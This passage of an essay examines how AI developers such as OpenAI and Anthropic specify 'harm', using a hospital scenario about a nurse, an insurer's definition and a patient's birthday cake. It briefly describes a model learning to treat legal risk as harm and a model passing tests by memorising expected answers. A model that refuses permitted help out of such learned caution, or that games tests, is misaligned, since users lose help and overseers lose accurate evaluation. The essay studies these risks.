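
OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for model behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, one version has a part called "Stay in bounds", which explains how a model balances users' autonomy with precautions against facilitating harm. The same version explicitly embraces intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. Avoiding harm therefore appears beside aims that may conflict with it, as respect for someone's autonomy does when he wants a slice of birthday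 cake.

When a developer uses a moral word in its ordinary sense, nobody can complain that it has changed the subject. If a patient asks whether a model's advice harmed him, he and the developer mean the same thing by "harmed", and he can argue his case by pointing to what happened to him. The document keeps whatever authority the ordinary concept has. The developer also does not have to anticipate every betrayed confidence, which the committee failed to do.

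But the concept a model ends up using depends on the text it learned from, the examples its developers chose and the answers they rewarded, so the document doesn't determine it. If the people who rate a model's answers tend to mark down whatever might get the company sued, the model may come to treat legal risk as harm. The hospital did much the same when it adopted the insurer's definition, though there the nurse had a memorandum to object to. Omissions are also much easier to notice in an explicit definition than in a concept a model has picked up from millions of examples. When Richens and colleagues set utility equal to the reduction in symptoms, for example, a reader can notice that side effects are missing.

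Anthropic also wants its models to understand the reasons behind the rules, and it explains much of its thinking in the constitution in the hope that Claude will come to agree. If this works, a hospital's system might raise the nurse's question itself when told to count only healthy days. The committee might then hear the objection before any patient suffered. But developers can train a system to raise objections as well as to follow a definition, so the committee would have to judge the objection on its merits, as it should have done with the nurse's.

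The hospital can also test its system on the brother's question and the request for cake. If the system keeps the diagnosis private and lets the patient have his cake, it has handled both cases correctly by the ordinary standard. But a model that had only learned to withhold diagnoses and allow cake would give the same two answers, so the staff should then test it on cases that nobody had in mind during training.
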